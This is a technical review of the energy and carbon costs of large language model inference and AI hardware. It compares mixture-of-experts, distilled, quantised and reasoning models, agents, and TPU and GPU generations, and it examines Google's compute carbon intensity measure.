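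The researchers also tested a way to make tokens share more experts. Each token keeps its few top-ranked experts, and its remaining places go to experts already in use for other tokens in the batch. This cut energy per token by 12% in batches of 16 and by 18% in batches of 64. It changed the model's most likely next token in 7–8% of cases, but any effect on two standard benchmarks was too small to distinguish from chance.

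With very small batches, a mixture-of-experts model can use much more energy than a dense model with a similar number of active parameters. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares two such pairs on an NVIDIA H200. The mixture-of-experts models are OLMoE, which has about 7 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active, and Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 2.7 billion active. The table gives each model's energy per generated token as a multiple of its dense counterpart's, for ten-token answers.

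| Requests in the batch | Prompt length (tokens) | OLMoE ÷ Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen1.5-MoE ÷ Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 512 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

Larger batches narrowed the gap, and longer prompts narrowed it further, because they give each expert more tokens to process at once. Some of the penalty came from the standard code the researchers used, which runs the experts one after another and leaves the GPU idle part of the time while it still draws power. Pina and De Silva wrote a version that runs the selected experts together, and it used less than half the energy. A ninefold penalty is therefore unlikely in a well-run data centre.

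The problem is milder on small devices. On a Jetson, a compact NVIDIA computer for robots and other equipment, OLMoE used about 2.1 times as much energy per token as Llama 3.2 1B, according to *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026). The paper's conclusion that energy on such devices follows total parameters seems too strong, because OLMoE has seven times as many total parameters as the Llama model but used only about twice the energy.

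### Memory and the number of chips

Holding all the experts in memory also limits the batch size, because the stored keys and values of each request need space too. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the ML.ENERGY project at the University of Michigan, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model fits on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, but leaves room for a batch of only 64 requests. With two H100s the batch can grow to 2,048, and the lowest achievable energy per token falls by 68%. On a B200, which has 180 gigabytes, one GPU is enough and a second only adds overhead.

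The same project compared Qwen3 models on B200s, each with the batch size and number of GPUs that used the least energy. Qwen3-30B-A3B used 3.56 times less energy per token than the dense 32-billion-parameter model. Qwen3-235B-A22B used more energy per token than the dense model, even though it activates only 22 billion parameters, because it needs more GPUs to hold the rest.

Neither comparison matches models by quality. If the AMD estimate of four to six times holds here, the 30B model is about as good as a dense model with 12 to 18 billion parameters, so Qwen's dense 14B model would be a fairer comparison. Assuming that energy use rises in proportion to size among dense models, the 14B model would use about 1.6 times as much energy as the 30B model. By the same reasoning, the 235B model is equivalent to a dense model with around 110 billion parameters, so its higher energy use than a 32B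 model is weak evidence against sparsity.

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena argue that a dense model usually outperforms a mixture-of-experts model of equal quality in serving. Processing a large batch requires reading practically all of the experts, while the equivalent dense model has far fewer parameters to read. In their simulation of 64 GPUs, a dense equivalent of DeepSeek-V3 generates text 2.1 times as fast with about 1,000 tokens of context and 4.5 times as fast with 128,000. Most of the difference comes from communication between chips when the context is short and from reading the experts when it is long. They suggest training a mixture-of-experts model and then transferring what it has learned to a dense model for serving.

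The simulation probably overstates the dense model's advantage. It gives the dense equivalent about 105 billion parameters, whereas five times the 37 billion that DeepSeek-V3 activates would be 185 billion. It also spreads the experts over at most eight GPUs, while DeepSeek used 64 in training. Spreading them over more GPUs lets each expert process tokens from more requests each time its weights are read from memory. The results also measure speed rather than energy use, though the two are often related.

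### Google's claim of 10 to 100 times

Elsworth and colleagues state that mixture-of-experts designs reduce computation and data transfer by a factor of 10 to 100, but they give no separate measurement. The lower end is realistic for computation relative to a dense model of the same total size, since the ratio of total to active parameters is about 10 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 12 for GLaM and 18 for DeepSeek-V3. However, few developers would need a dense model that large. The AMD estimate implies a four- to sixfold saving over a dense model of equal quality, which is close to the factor of 5–10 that Patterson and colleagues gave in 2022 for efficient models.

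The claim about data transfer is harder to defend for a busy server. A single token in Qwen3-30B-A3B needs a sixteenth of the experts, but a batch of 64 needs 60% of them, which cuts the expert data read by a factor of only 1.7. Google has not published how many experts Gemini has or its typical batch size, so outsiders cannot calculate the corresponding figure.

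## Smaller models, distillation and shorter answers

The energy needed to answer a request is roughly the number of tokens the model writes multiplied by the energy per token. A smaller model usually uses less energy per token, and a shorter answer has fewer tokens. Developers who offer large and small versions of a model, or a switch for longer reasoning, can save energy by using the large version or longer reasoning only for requests that need it.

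### How energy rises with model size

The AI Energy Score, a project led by researchers at the software company Salesforce and at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, compares models on standard tasks. Each model processes the same 1,000 queries ten times on NVIDIA H100s, one query at a time, and the score counts only the GPUs' energy. The AI Energy Score leaderboard gives these results for text generation:

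| Model | Parameters | Energy per 1,000 queries (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 16 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 26 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 34 billion | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 1,649 |

Up to 34 billion parameters, energy use rises a little more slowly than model size, but the next doubling, to about 70 billion, multiplies it by 29. Most of this jump seems to come from the test set-up rather than the model. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it does not fit on one 80-gigabyte H100. With a single query spread over several GPUs, each GPU probably spent much of its time waiting while still drawing power. *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) reports that in the project's later tests, a DeepSeek model built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama used far less energy, only 50 Wh, with its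 reasoning turned off.

*Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), by the French developer Mistral AI, reports that emissions for a given number of tokens are roughly proportional to a model's size. It summarises a life-cycle assessment of Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. A 400-token answer from the company's assistant emits 1.14 grams of CO2e, so a model a tenth as large would emit about 0.11 grams for an answer of the same length. The assessment uses location-based accounting and includes cooling and the manufacture of hardware, but leaves out users' own devices. Mistral had to approximate the emissions from making GPUs because no reliable inventory existed.

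Energy use is less closely proportional to model size when the models differ in design. Hugging Face's *The GPT-OSS models are here… and they're energy-efficient!* (2025) compares seven models on eight A100s, NVIDIA processors from 2020. A 100-token answer took 2.0 Wh with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 8.3 Wh with gpt-oss-120b and 17.4 Wh with a Qwen3 model of 30 billion parameters.

The broadest comparison is *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Yang and Armour (2026) at the University of Oxford. They tested 86 models on seven benchmarks, with a constant queue of requests to keep the GPUs busy. Energy use correlated more strongly with the number of tokens a model generated (rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.79) than with its number of active parameters (0.28 to 0.52).

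| Source | Hardware | Requests processed together | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score | H100s | 1 | GPU energy |
| Hugging Face | Eight A100s | Not stated | Computer energy, without cooling |
| Mistral AI | Not stated | Not stated | All data-centre electricity and hardware manufacture |
| Chung and colleagues | H100s and B200s | Varied, up to 2,048 | GPU energy |
| Yang and Armour | Six platforms, from a desktop GPU to eight H100s | As many as the serving software admits | GPU energy |

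These set-ups can affect measured energy use more than the choice of model does. Hugging Face's figure for Qwen3 30B works out at 625 joules per token. Chung and colleagues measured 0.15 joules per token, about 4,000 times less, for the dense Qwen3 32B on one B200 GPU with up to 512 conversations in progress. Comparisons between models are therefore reliable only within a single study.

### Distillation

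Distillation uses a large model, the teacher, to train a small one, the student:

1. The teacher reads a text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token.
2. The student does the same.
3. Training adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Ordinary text shows a small student model only which token came next. A large teacher model's probabilities also show which other tokens were plausible, so the student learns more from each token. A simpler method is to train the student on text the teacher generated, which is how DeepSeek made the small versions of its reasoning model R1.

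On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, a distilled version of GPT-2 uses 39% less energy than the original, and a distilled version of the summarising model BART uses 27% less. The leaderboard does not measure quality, but DistilBERT, an early distilled model from 2019, kept about 97% of the score of Google's BERT on a set of language tests with 40% fewer parameters. Savings are much larger where a specialised model can replace a general one. A DistilBERT model that judges whether a review is positive uses 0.22 Wh per 1,000 queries, while the 11-billion-parameter T5 uses 27.8 Wh, about 126 times as much.

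Google distilled its Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite models from larger ones. According to Elsworth and colleagues, the models' small size saves further energy because Google can process more requests together and still answer quickly enough. Google has not published the models' sizes or how much energy distillation saves. It reports only a combined figure for all its model improvements, a 23-fold reduction in energy per prompt.

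Distillation also adds to the energy used in training. Running a model takes two operations per active parameter per token, and training one takes six, so running a teacher ten times the size of the student over the training text takes more than three times as many operations as training the student. A developer recovers that energy only if enough people use the smaller model.

### Training a small model for longer

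DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that, for a fixed amount of training computation, the best results come from increasing parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. This ratio does not account for the energy used to answer queries after training. A smaller model can reach the same quality if it trains on more text. Its training then takes more energy, but each answer takes less.

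One formula fitted to DeepMind's experiments implies that a model with 35 billion parameters would match Chinchilla after about 3.65 trillion tokens. The break-even point then follows from the rules of six and two operations:

1. Training the 70-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ operations.
2. Training the smaller one takes 6 × 35 billion × 3.65 trillion, or 7.7 × 10²³. That is 1.8 × 10²³ more.
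3. In use, the smaller model saves 2 × 35 billion operations per token, or 28 trillion for a 400-token answer.
4. Dividing the extra training by the saving per answer gives about 6.4 billion answers.

A chatbot with 100 million requests a day would pass that number of requests in about two months, while an internal company tool with 10,000 a day would take over 1,700 years. The break-even in energy would probably come sooner, because generating text usually takes more energy per operation than training does.

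Developers of popular models have gone far beyond this example. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

*Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) suggests comparing models fairly by dividing each model's training emissions by the number of requests it will answer in its lifetime and adding the result to the emissions of each request. Mistral reports total emissions of 20,400 tonnes for Large 2, about as much as 18 billion of its 400-token answers produce. If all of that came from training and the model gave only 1.8 billion answers, training would add ten times as much to each answer as serving does. The training share may be smaller, though, because Mistral describes the total both as the footprint of training and as the model's impact after 18 months of use.

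### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Developers commonly use 16-bit numbers, and 8-bit formats such as FP8 halve the memory these take. With 8-bit integers, if the largest absolute value in a block of numbers is 1.27, the software can divide the whole block by 0.01 so that every value fits between −127 and 127. It then stores 0.333 as 33 and later reads it back as 0.33. Each rounding error is small, but a model contains billions of such numbers.

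When a model uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the chip has less data to fetch from memory, and many chips also calculate faster. The energy saving is well below half because other operations still use energy, such as reading stored keys and values in a wider format. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of 16-bit and FP8 (8-bit) models on the same hardware. The FP8 models used 27% less energy on average, and the median score fell by 0.15 points out of 100, too little to distinguish from chance.

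On lightly loaded GPUs, FP8 can use more energy than 16-bit numbers. Chung and colleagues compared the formats at equal batch sizes:

| Requests in the batch | Comparisons in which FP8 used less energy | Median change in energy with FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +30% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% |

Converting numbers between formats takes extra work, and a small batch involves too little calculation for the GPU to benefit from its higher 8-bit speed. Yang and Armour's larger saving may come partly from smaller parameters leaving memory free for more requests. A comparison at equal batch sizes excludes this advantage.

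Rounding the numbers in a finished model can lower its quality because the model was not trained to handle the rounding errors. Google's Accurate Quantized Training applies the rounding during training, so the parameters adapt to it and the model can use the same low-precision numbers when it answers users. Elsworth and colleagues say the method saves energy without making answers worse, but they publish no measurements of its effect on energy use or answer quality.

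### Routing

A router sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model. It may be a small classifier that reads each request first, or the system may let the small model try every request and send the large model those that the small one seems to have answered badly.

The energy saved by routing easy requests to a smaller model depends on how many requests that model can handle. If it uses a fifth of the large model's energy per request and receives 80% of requests, average energy falls to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1, or 36% of what the large model alone would use. If the small model tries every request first, the figure is 40%, because the hard requests use both models. Answers get worse when the router sends hard requests to the small model, and the router also uses some energy.

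A model that answers directly can realistically use a fifth of the energy of one that reasons at length, so routing requests to it can save energy. In each of the three groups of models that Yang and Armour compared, one without reasoning came within five points of the best score with a quarter to a sixth of the energy. There is less evidence from commercial services. Google uses routing in the Gemini assistant, and Elsworth and colleagues include the routing models in their energy total, but Google does not report what share of requests each Gemini model answers.

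### Reasoning and the length of answers

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps, usually hidden from the user, before they answer. Published estimates of the energy this takes range from about a fifth more to several hundred times as much, mainly because researchers have compared different things.

| Source | Comparison | Energy with reasoning ÷ without |
|---|---|---|
| *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) | Same model on two sets of maths problems | 1.2 and 1.8 |
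| Yang and Armour | Same models on the same seven benchmarks | 3.7 on average |
| Chung and colleagues | Difficult problems with reasoning, conversation without | 25 on average |
| Metz and Bass, on the AI Energy Score | Models on 1,000 prompts | 30 on average, over 500 for one model |

The highest ratios of energy use with reasoning to energy use without it are misleading. One of Microsoft's Phi 4 models used 9,462 Wh for the 1,000 prompts with reasoning and only 18 Wh without. A configuration file from the project's first version, which Hugging Face hosts, fixes text answers at ten tokens. If the project kept that limit for models without reasoning, it compared full reasoning with only the first ten tokens of an answer. The energy use fits this explanation, since 18 Wh per 1,000 prompts is about 66 joules per prompt, too little for a GPU handling one request at a time to produce a long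 answer.

The 25-fold difference is partly due to a change of task. Chung and colleagues' results for Qwen3 32B on one B200 show where it comes from. Difficult problems with reasoning needed 11 times as many tokens as conversation. At the same batch size, each token took 1.5 times as much energy because the model read back a longer store of keys and values. That store also filled the memory and limited the batch to 128 requests instead of 512, which raised the energy per token by another factor of 1.4. Together, these factors meant that an answer used 23 times as much energy, at 2,192 joules (0.61 Wh) instead of 95 (0.03 Wh).

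Tokens late in a very long answer take more energy to generate than early ones. When Yang and Armour let four models write up to 128,000 tokens, energy per token rose by a factor of 2 to 4.9 between the beginning and the end. *Where Does the Energy Go?*, by contrast, reports almost no difference in energy per token with reasoning on or off. The GPU in that study used about 17.5 joules per token, over 100 times as much as Chung and colleagues' busy B200, so it was probably handling very few requests and had memory to spare. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that longer answers can even lower the energy per token on a lightly used GPU. A longer answer spreads the fixed energy use over more tokens, but the request as a whole can still use more energy.

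Yang and Armour's factor of 3.7 is the best guide to the effect of turning reasoning on for a given model and task. Reasoning raised scores by a median of 4.5 points out of 100, but the gain varied greatly between model families. NVIDIA's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, while 8 of 14 Qwen models did worse with reasoning. This was partly because a limit on answer length cut off 17% of responses with reasoning and 3% of those without. Raising the limit recovered up to 25 points on AIME, a demanding maths competition, but used up to 6.1 times as much energy.

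Some models let the user set the amount of reasoning. On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, switching from high to low reasoning cuts energy use by 79% for gpt-oss-20b and by 38% for gpt-oss-120b. Asking for brevity also saves energy on ordinary answers. In Hugging Face's tests, shortening the answer from 100 tokens to 25 cut energy use by 76% for gpt-oss-20b and by 49% for Llama 3.1 70B.

### Agents

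An agent carries out a task in several steps. It plans, uses tools such as a web search or a program, reads the results and decides what to do next. Each step is another request to the model, which often includes the growing record of earlier steps.

*Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Song, 2026) found that systems of several cooperating agents used 6.36 times as much energy on average as a single query to the model for software tasks. The study tested six open models on three types of hardware across five tasks, including writing code and finding security flaws. Extra agents improved the detection of security flaws but otherwise brought limited gains. Of the 66 set-ups that offered the best accuracy for their energy use, 59 had one agent or none.

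Open-ended work can raise energy use by much larger multiples. *La IA agéntica promete hacer tareas completas por nosotros* (Parolari, 2026) describes research at the South Korean university KAIST in which agent requests used up to 136.5 times as much energy as a chatbot request. Part of the waste came from GPUs that stayed on while the agent waited for its tools. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2026) estimates a median of 0.31 Wh for an ordinary query to a leading model, and more than ten times that for long reasoning and agent tasks.

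The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated from the logs of his personal AI agent that the median prompt used about 600 times as much energy as a chatbot query. Fast Company Middle East prints this as 150 kilowatt-hours, but 600 times Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours is about 150 watt-hours. Hausfather's agent may start 20 others to complete one instruction, so his estimate reflects heavy rather than average use. A per-prompt comparison also leaves out the many chatbot queries or hours of computer work that one such instruction may replace.

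### When a small model loses its advantage

A small model can use more energy than a large one if it writes much longer answers or often fails. If the user or a program can check each answer and ask again, the average energy per correct answer is:

> energy per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

A small model that uses a fifth as much energy per token as a large one loses its advantage if it needs five times as many tokens, or if it needs two and a half times as many and succeeds half as often. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that checking takes little energy. If the small model can never solve a problem, more attempts only waste energy.

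A smaller model can use more energy than a larger one. In the AI Energy Score results, SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, used 12,791 Wh for 1,000 queries with reasoning on. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used 8,504 Wh at its highest reasoning setting and 5,313 Wh at its lowest. The effective difference in size is smaller than the total parameter counts suggest, because gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only about 5 billion parameters per token.

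Yang and Armour found a larger gap in energy use between two models of similar size. IBM's Granite 4.2 30B scored 77.6 with reasoning and used an average of 1,307 Wh per benchmark. Google's Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, scored 79.5 without reasoning and used 49 Wh, about 1/27 as much.

Energy per correct answer is a better basis for choosing a model than energy per token or the number of tokens alone, because it accounts for both, as well as for failures. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which estimates the energy use of commercial models, assumes that every model produces the same number of tokens, so it largely misses the extra energy used by longer answers. In Yang and Armour's tests, ranking models by token count alone put 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order of energy use. Among models that solved over 80% of the AIME problems, energy per correct answer ranged from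 1.5 to 50 Wh, depending on the model and the hardware.

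## Processors and the emissions of making them

A well-designed model needs fewer operations for the same job, and the processor largely determines how much energy each operation takes. Accelerators, the processors built for machine learning, do more work per unit of energy than general-purpose processors, and newer ones usually do more than older ones. Making a chip also causes emissions, so replacing one that still works reduces total emissions only if the new chip saves enough electricity to offset the emissions from making it.

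### Why accelerators need less energy

Fetching a number from main memory can take thousands of times as much energy as calculating with it. In 2022 Patterson and colleagues put one access to main memory at 1,300 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and one 16-bit operation at 0.21 picojoules, a ratio of about 6,200. An efficient chip therefore uses each number as many times as possible after fetching it.

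Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, which combines each number with many others. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) do this in a systolic array, a grid of thousands of multipliers. A typical design works like this:

1. The chip loads a block of the model's parameters into the grid, one per multiplier.
2. The numbers that represent the tokens enter at one edge and move across the grid, one multiplier per tick of the chip's clock.
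3. Each multiplier multiplies the passing number by its own parameter, adds the result to a running total and hands the total to its neighbour.
4. The finished totals leave at another edge.

The running totals do not go back to memory during the calculation. In an array 128 multipliers wide, each number that enters is used in 128 multiplications. An array twice as wide and twice as high has four times as many multipliers and uses each number twice as often. Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* that TPUs may be more efficient than typical accelerators because they have one or two very large arrays instead of many small ones. However, a small matrix leaves much of a large array idle.

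The number of operations is also a poor guide to energy use because fetching data takes energy too. A chip that writes text for one user fetches each active parameter and performs only two operations with it. Even if a memory access that used 1,300 picojoules delivered four parameters, fetching each would take 325 picojoules, nearly 800 times the 0.42 picojoules for the two operations. If 64 requests share the fetch, the ratio falls to about 12, although the number of operations per token stays the same. Memory in modern accelerators generally uses less energy per access, so the real ratios are lower. The 2022 paper also mentions an automated search that found models that ran faster despite using 2.4 times as many operations.

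### Peak and measured performance

In 2021 Patterson and colleagues compared the TPU v2 with NVIDIA's P100 from the same period. The TPU ran a standard Transformer 4.3 times as fast and used 1.3 times less power. Its performance per watt was 5.6 times better on that model and 6.2 times better on the Evolved Transformer. The TPU's peak speed is only 2.4 times the P100's, but it reached about 63% of its peak on the Transformer, while the P100 reached about 35%.

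The P100 is a weak opponent, because NVIDIA designed it for graphics. Its successor, the V100, has circuits for machine learning, and its specifications look better than those of Google's TPU v3. The measurements point the other way:

| | V100 | TPU v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | 125 | 123 |
| Rated power of the chip (watts) | 300 | 450 |
| Energy per trillion operations, from these ratings (joules) | 2.4 | 3.7 |
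| Measured speed (trillion operations per second) | 24.6 | 42.6 |
| Measured power, with the chip's share of the server (watts) | 330 | 283 |
| Energy per trillion operations, measured (joules) | 13.4 | 6.6 |

The V100 should do 1.5 times as much work per joule as the TPU v3 according to their ratings, but the TPU v3 did 2.0 times as much as the V100 when measured. Speed and power contribute about equally to the reversal. The V100 ran at 20% of its peak speed and the TPU at 35%. Including its share of the server, the V100 also drew 10% more power than its rating, while the TPU drew 37% less. The V100 has a turbo mode that keeps it close to its power limit, and TPUs have no such mode.

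The factor of 2.0 reflects other differences besides the chips. The TPU figures are averages for four Google models, while the V100 figures come from GPT-3 alone, which another company trained with different software and probably on many more chips. A fair test would be to run the same model on both types of chip.

Rated power is a poor substitute for measured power. A chip's rated power is the most heat that its cooling system must handle, and Schneider and colleagues found that for TPUs it was at least twice the average power in use. In Google's 2022 comparison, which is based on measurements, the TPU v4 was 13.7 times as energy-efficient as the P100. Google attributes this to more specialised circuits, newer manufacturing technology and software that keeps more of the chip busy. The gain is well above the factor of 2–5 that Google generally claims for choosing a good processor.

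### Recent generations of GPUs

Measurements of newer chips' energy use are harder to find than claims about their speed. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) describes the optional power test in MLPerf, the industry's standard set of speed tests. The power test covers whole machines, including ordinary processors, memory and fans, but not the cooling of the building. Only 12 of the 1,841 results analysed in the paper were for training. Companies often skip the power test. Genkina's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reports that only Lenovo submitted a power measurement in a later round of training tests, so nobody could compare the energy use of the competing chips.

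Tschand and colleagues compared successive versions of an unnamed accelerator running the language model BERT with the same software, which isolates the effect of the hardware. The latest version was 1.72 times as fast as the first and used 38% of the power, so it did about 4.5 times the work per joule. MLPerf has not verified these figures. They also report gains of over 100 times in about a year for two larger language models, but that comparison does not separate the effect of better chips from that of better software.

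The number of chips also affects energy use. When companies adapted the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to a new task, using 64 times as many accelerators cut the time by 93% but raised total energy use 3.8-fold, because the chips spent more time exchanging data and the network equipment also needed power. Using more chips to finish sooner can therefore cancel most of the savings from a better chip.

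Faster memory can reduce the energy a GPU uses. NVIDIA's H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100, but it can read 4.8 terabytes per second from memory instead of 3.35. In tests of three small Llama models, Vellaisamy and colleagues found that the H200 used 16–39% less energy per token. The smallest saving was for the largest model under the heaviest load, which is closer to conditions in a busy data centre. The two GPUs also came in different versions with different power use, so memory may not explain the whole saving.

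Chung and colleagues compared NVIDIA's H100 GPU with the B200, from the next generation, Blackwell. For each GPU, they chose the set-up that used the least energy while keeping the delay between tokens within a set limit. The B200 used less GPU energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. The largest saving was 82%, for Qwen3 235B.

The H100 used less energy than the B200 mainly when the delay limit was tight. At a limit of 50 milliseconds, Qwen3 30B used 53% less energy on two H100s than on one B200. Splitting the model over two GPUs generated each token faster, so the H100s could process 128 requests at once within the limit, while the B200 could process only 64.

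The B300, an updated Blackwell chip, can be slower than the B200. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) reports that eight B200s generated 24–27% more tokens per second than eight B300s with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Software seems to be part of the reason. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the time to begin an answer differed by a factor of 2.1 between two B300 machines with identical chips, because one ran an unfinished version of the serving program. When the B200 and the B300 with the finished version both used 8-bit numbers, the smaller model ran 19% faster on the B300.

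Zand and colleagues measured power only for image models, but those results help explain the differences. The B300 did 11% more work per joule than the B200 on an image-recognition Transformer, which consists of a few large matrix multiplications. It did only a third as much on a network made of many small operations, where it drew 36% of its rated power, which suggests it was idle much of the time. The researchers could not tell whether the delay came from launching each operation or from poorly tuned software.

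NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that the company's newest system, Vera Rubin, has up to 3.7 times the throughput of the previous system, which uses B300s. Throughput measures speed, so the energy saving could be much smaller if the new system draws more power. Based on measurements, a developer who already has recent GPUs can expect a new generation to cut energy per token by about a third when the software is ready for it. That is a factor of about 1.5, well below Google's 2–5.

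### Google's life-cycle study

None of these comparisons include the emissions from making the chips. Schneider and colleagues, all at Google, estimated that manufacturing and transport emit 208 to 585 kg of CO2e per chip across five types of TPU. They describe their results as the first published manufacturing emissions for an AI accelerator. Without such figures, one earlier study used a placeholder of 150 kg per GPU, which its original source called arbitrary.

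The researchers started with a list of each TPU machine's parts. To estimate the emissions from making the chips, they used the research institute imec's computer model of a semiconductor factory, which accounts for each chip's size, the share of defective chips and the local electricity supply. They then added the emissions from the metal parts and circuit boards, transport from Asia and a share of the data centre's construction.

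The researchers estimated operational emissions from power measurements. Sensors in the power supplies of Google's TPU machines record average power every five minutes. The researchers extrapolated a month of these readings to an assumed life of six years and added 10% for cooling and other overhead. They then multiplied the energy by Google's average carbon intensity for 2023, which was 366 grams per kWh by location-based accounting and 135 by market-based accounting.

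Newer chips are larger and do far more work, so comparing emissions per chip would be misleading. The study instead introduced compute carbon intensity (CCI):

> CCI = (embodied emissions + operational emissions) ÷ operations performed during the chip's life

Google expresses a processor's emissions in grams of CO2e per exaFLOP, which is 10¹⁸ operations. The operational part is the energy used per exaFLOP multiplied by the carbon intensity of the electricity. The TPU v6e uses 0.86 kWh per exaFLOP, which at 366 grams per kWh gives about 315 grams. Training GPT-3 took 4.1 kWh per exaFLOP, nearly five times as much energy.

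| TPU | First used | Embodied (kg per chip) | Operational, market-based (kg per chip) | Operational, location-based (kg per chip) | CCI, market-based (g) | CCI, location-based (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | 2020 | 386 | 1,166 | 3,137 | 460 | 1,043 |
| v5e | 2023 | 402 | 1,154 | 3,104 | 398 | 896 |
| v6e | 2024 | 692 | 2,141 | 5,759 | 156 | 354 |
| v4 | 2020 | 693 | 2,301 | 6,187 | 342 | 788 |
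| v5p | 2023 | 1,101 | 4,288 | 11,532 | 283 | 663 |

The first three are versatile chips for both training and serving, and the last two are more powerful chips aimed at training large models. Among the versatile chips, CCI fell by about two-thirds in four years, from 460 grams to 156. Each v6e causes more emissions than a v4i, both in manufacture and in use, but performs over five times as many operations. The improvement was even larger in the raw data because Google kept the newer chips busier, so the researchers reweighted the data to compare chips in use for the same share of the time.

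Manufacturing emissions per chip nearly doubled between Google's TPU v5e and v6e, mainly because Google tripled the memory of the server that controls the chips. But the v6e's peak speed is 4.7 times the v5e's, so manufacturing emissions per exaFLOP fell from 103 grams to 38 grams. Across all five TPU types, memory accounts for about 38% of manufacturing emissions.

CCI can also give a rough estimate of the emissions from training a whole model. GPT-3 took about 314,000 exaFLOPs to train. On TPU v4s, at 342 grams per exaFLOP, training it would have emitted about 107 tonnes by market-based accounting, including 25 tonnes of embodied emissions. The location-based figure of about 247 tonnes is fairer to compare with the original estimate of 552 tonnes, which left out manufacturing.

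### Ironwood and the limits of the measure

In April 2026, Google's *AI infrastructure efficiency* (Huang and Patterson, 2026) reported that the CCI of Ironwood, the company's seventh-generation TPU, was 3.7 times better than the v5p's, based on measurements from that January. Each Ironwood chip performs about five times as many operations as a v5p, so its total emissions are still about a third higher.

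Embodied emissions make up 23% of Ironwood's CCI by market-based accounting and 8% by location-based accounting. They are roughly 16 or 17 grams per exaFLOP in both cases, but operational emissions are higher by the location-based method, at 195 grams. Ironwood's improvement over the v5p is nearly the same by either method, because the v5p's operational emissions are also higher by location-based accounting, at 712 grams.

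The earlier study put the v5p's location-based operational emissions lower, at 605 grams. Compared with that figure, Ironwood's advantage in operation would be about three times instead of 3.7. Google does not explain why the v5p's figure rose. The company may have moved the work that suited the v5p best to newer chips, or the statistical adjustment for use may have changed when Google added Ironwood to the comparison.

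CCI also treats 8-bit and 16-bit operations as equal, although an 8-bit operation uses less energy. Switching to 8-bit numbers therefore improves a company's CCI even on the same chip. Huang and Patterson list 8-bit numbers among the reasons for Ironwood's result, but do not say how much of the gain comes from them. They also credit mixture-of-experts models, which need fewer operations, but that does not in itself lower the emissions per operation.

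CCI is an average over whatever work Google's chips are doing at the time, so it can be wrong for a particular job. Schneider and colleagues ran the same two training jobs on the v5e and the v6e: supervised fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains it on people's ratings.

| Change from v5e to v6e | Fine-tuning | Human feedback |
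|---|---|---|
| CCI while the job ran | −43% | −41% |
| Emissions per training step | −27% | −39% |

Across all Google's chips, CCI (emissions per operation) was 61% lower for the v6e than for the v5e. Both jobs saved less than that, perhaps because some of the general improvement comes from using less power when idle. In the fine-tuning job, emissions per step fell much less than CCI did, which implies that the v6e performed about 29% more operations than the v5e for the same step. CCI therefore overstated the v6e's advantage. Emissions per completed step are a more reliable measure when a company can run the same job on both chips.

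The study also excludes network equipment and separate storage machines, which large training runs need. Google keeps the sizes of some of the chips secret, so outsiders cannot recalculate their manufacturing emissions.

### When a new chip repays its manufacture

The table of TPU emissions makes it possible to estimate how long a new v6e takes to repay its embodied emissions when it takes over work from v5e chips. By market-based accounting:

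1. A v6e emits 2,141 kg in operation over six years, or 357 kg a year. At 118 grams per exaFLOP for operation alone, it performs about 3,020 exaFLOPs a year, as much as 4.6 v5e chips.
2. The v5e chips emit 295 grams per exaFLOP in operation, so the same work on them would emit about 892 kg.
3. The v6e therefore saves 535 kg a year.
4. Its embodied emissions are 692 kg, which it repays in about 1.3 years.

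With location-based accounting, the new chip cuts emissions by about 1,450 kg a year, which offsets its embodied emissions in about half a year. Under either accounting method, the chip then continues to reduce emissions for most of its six-year life.

This calculation ignores the embodied emissions of the v5e chips, because scrapping the chips early would not undo those emissions. It also assumes that both types of chip do useful work at the average rate in the study, that the carbon intensity of electricity stays at its 2023 level, and that an operation is equally useful on either chip.

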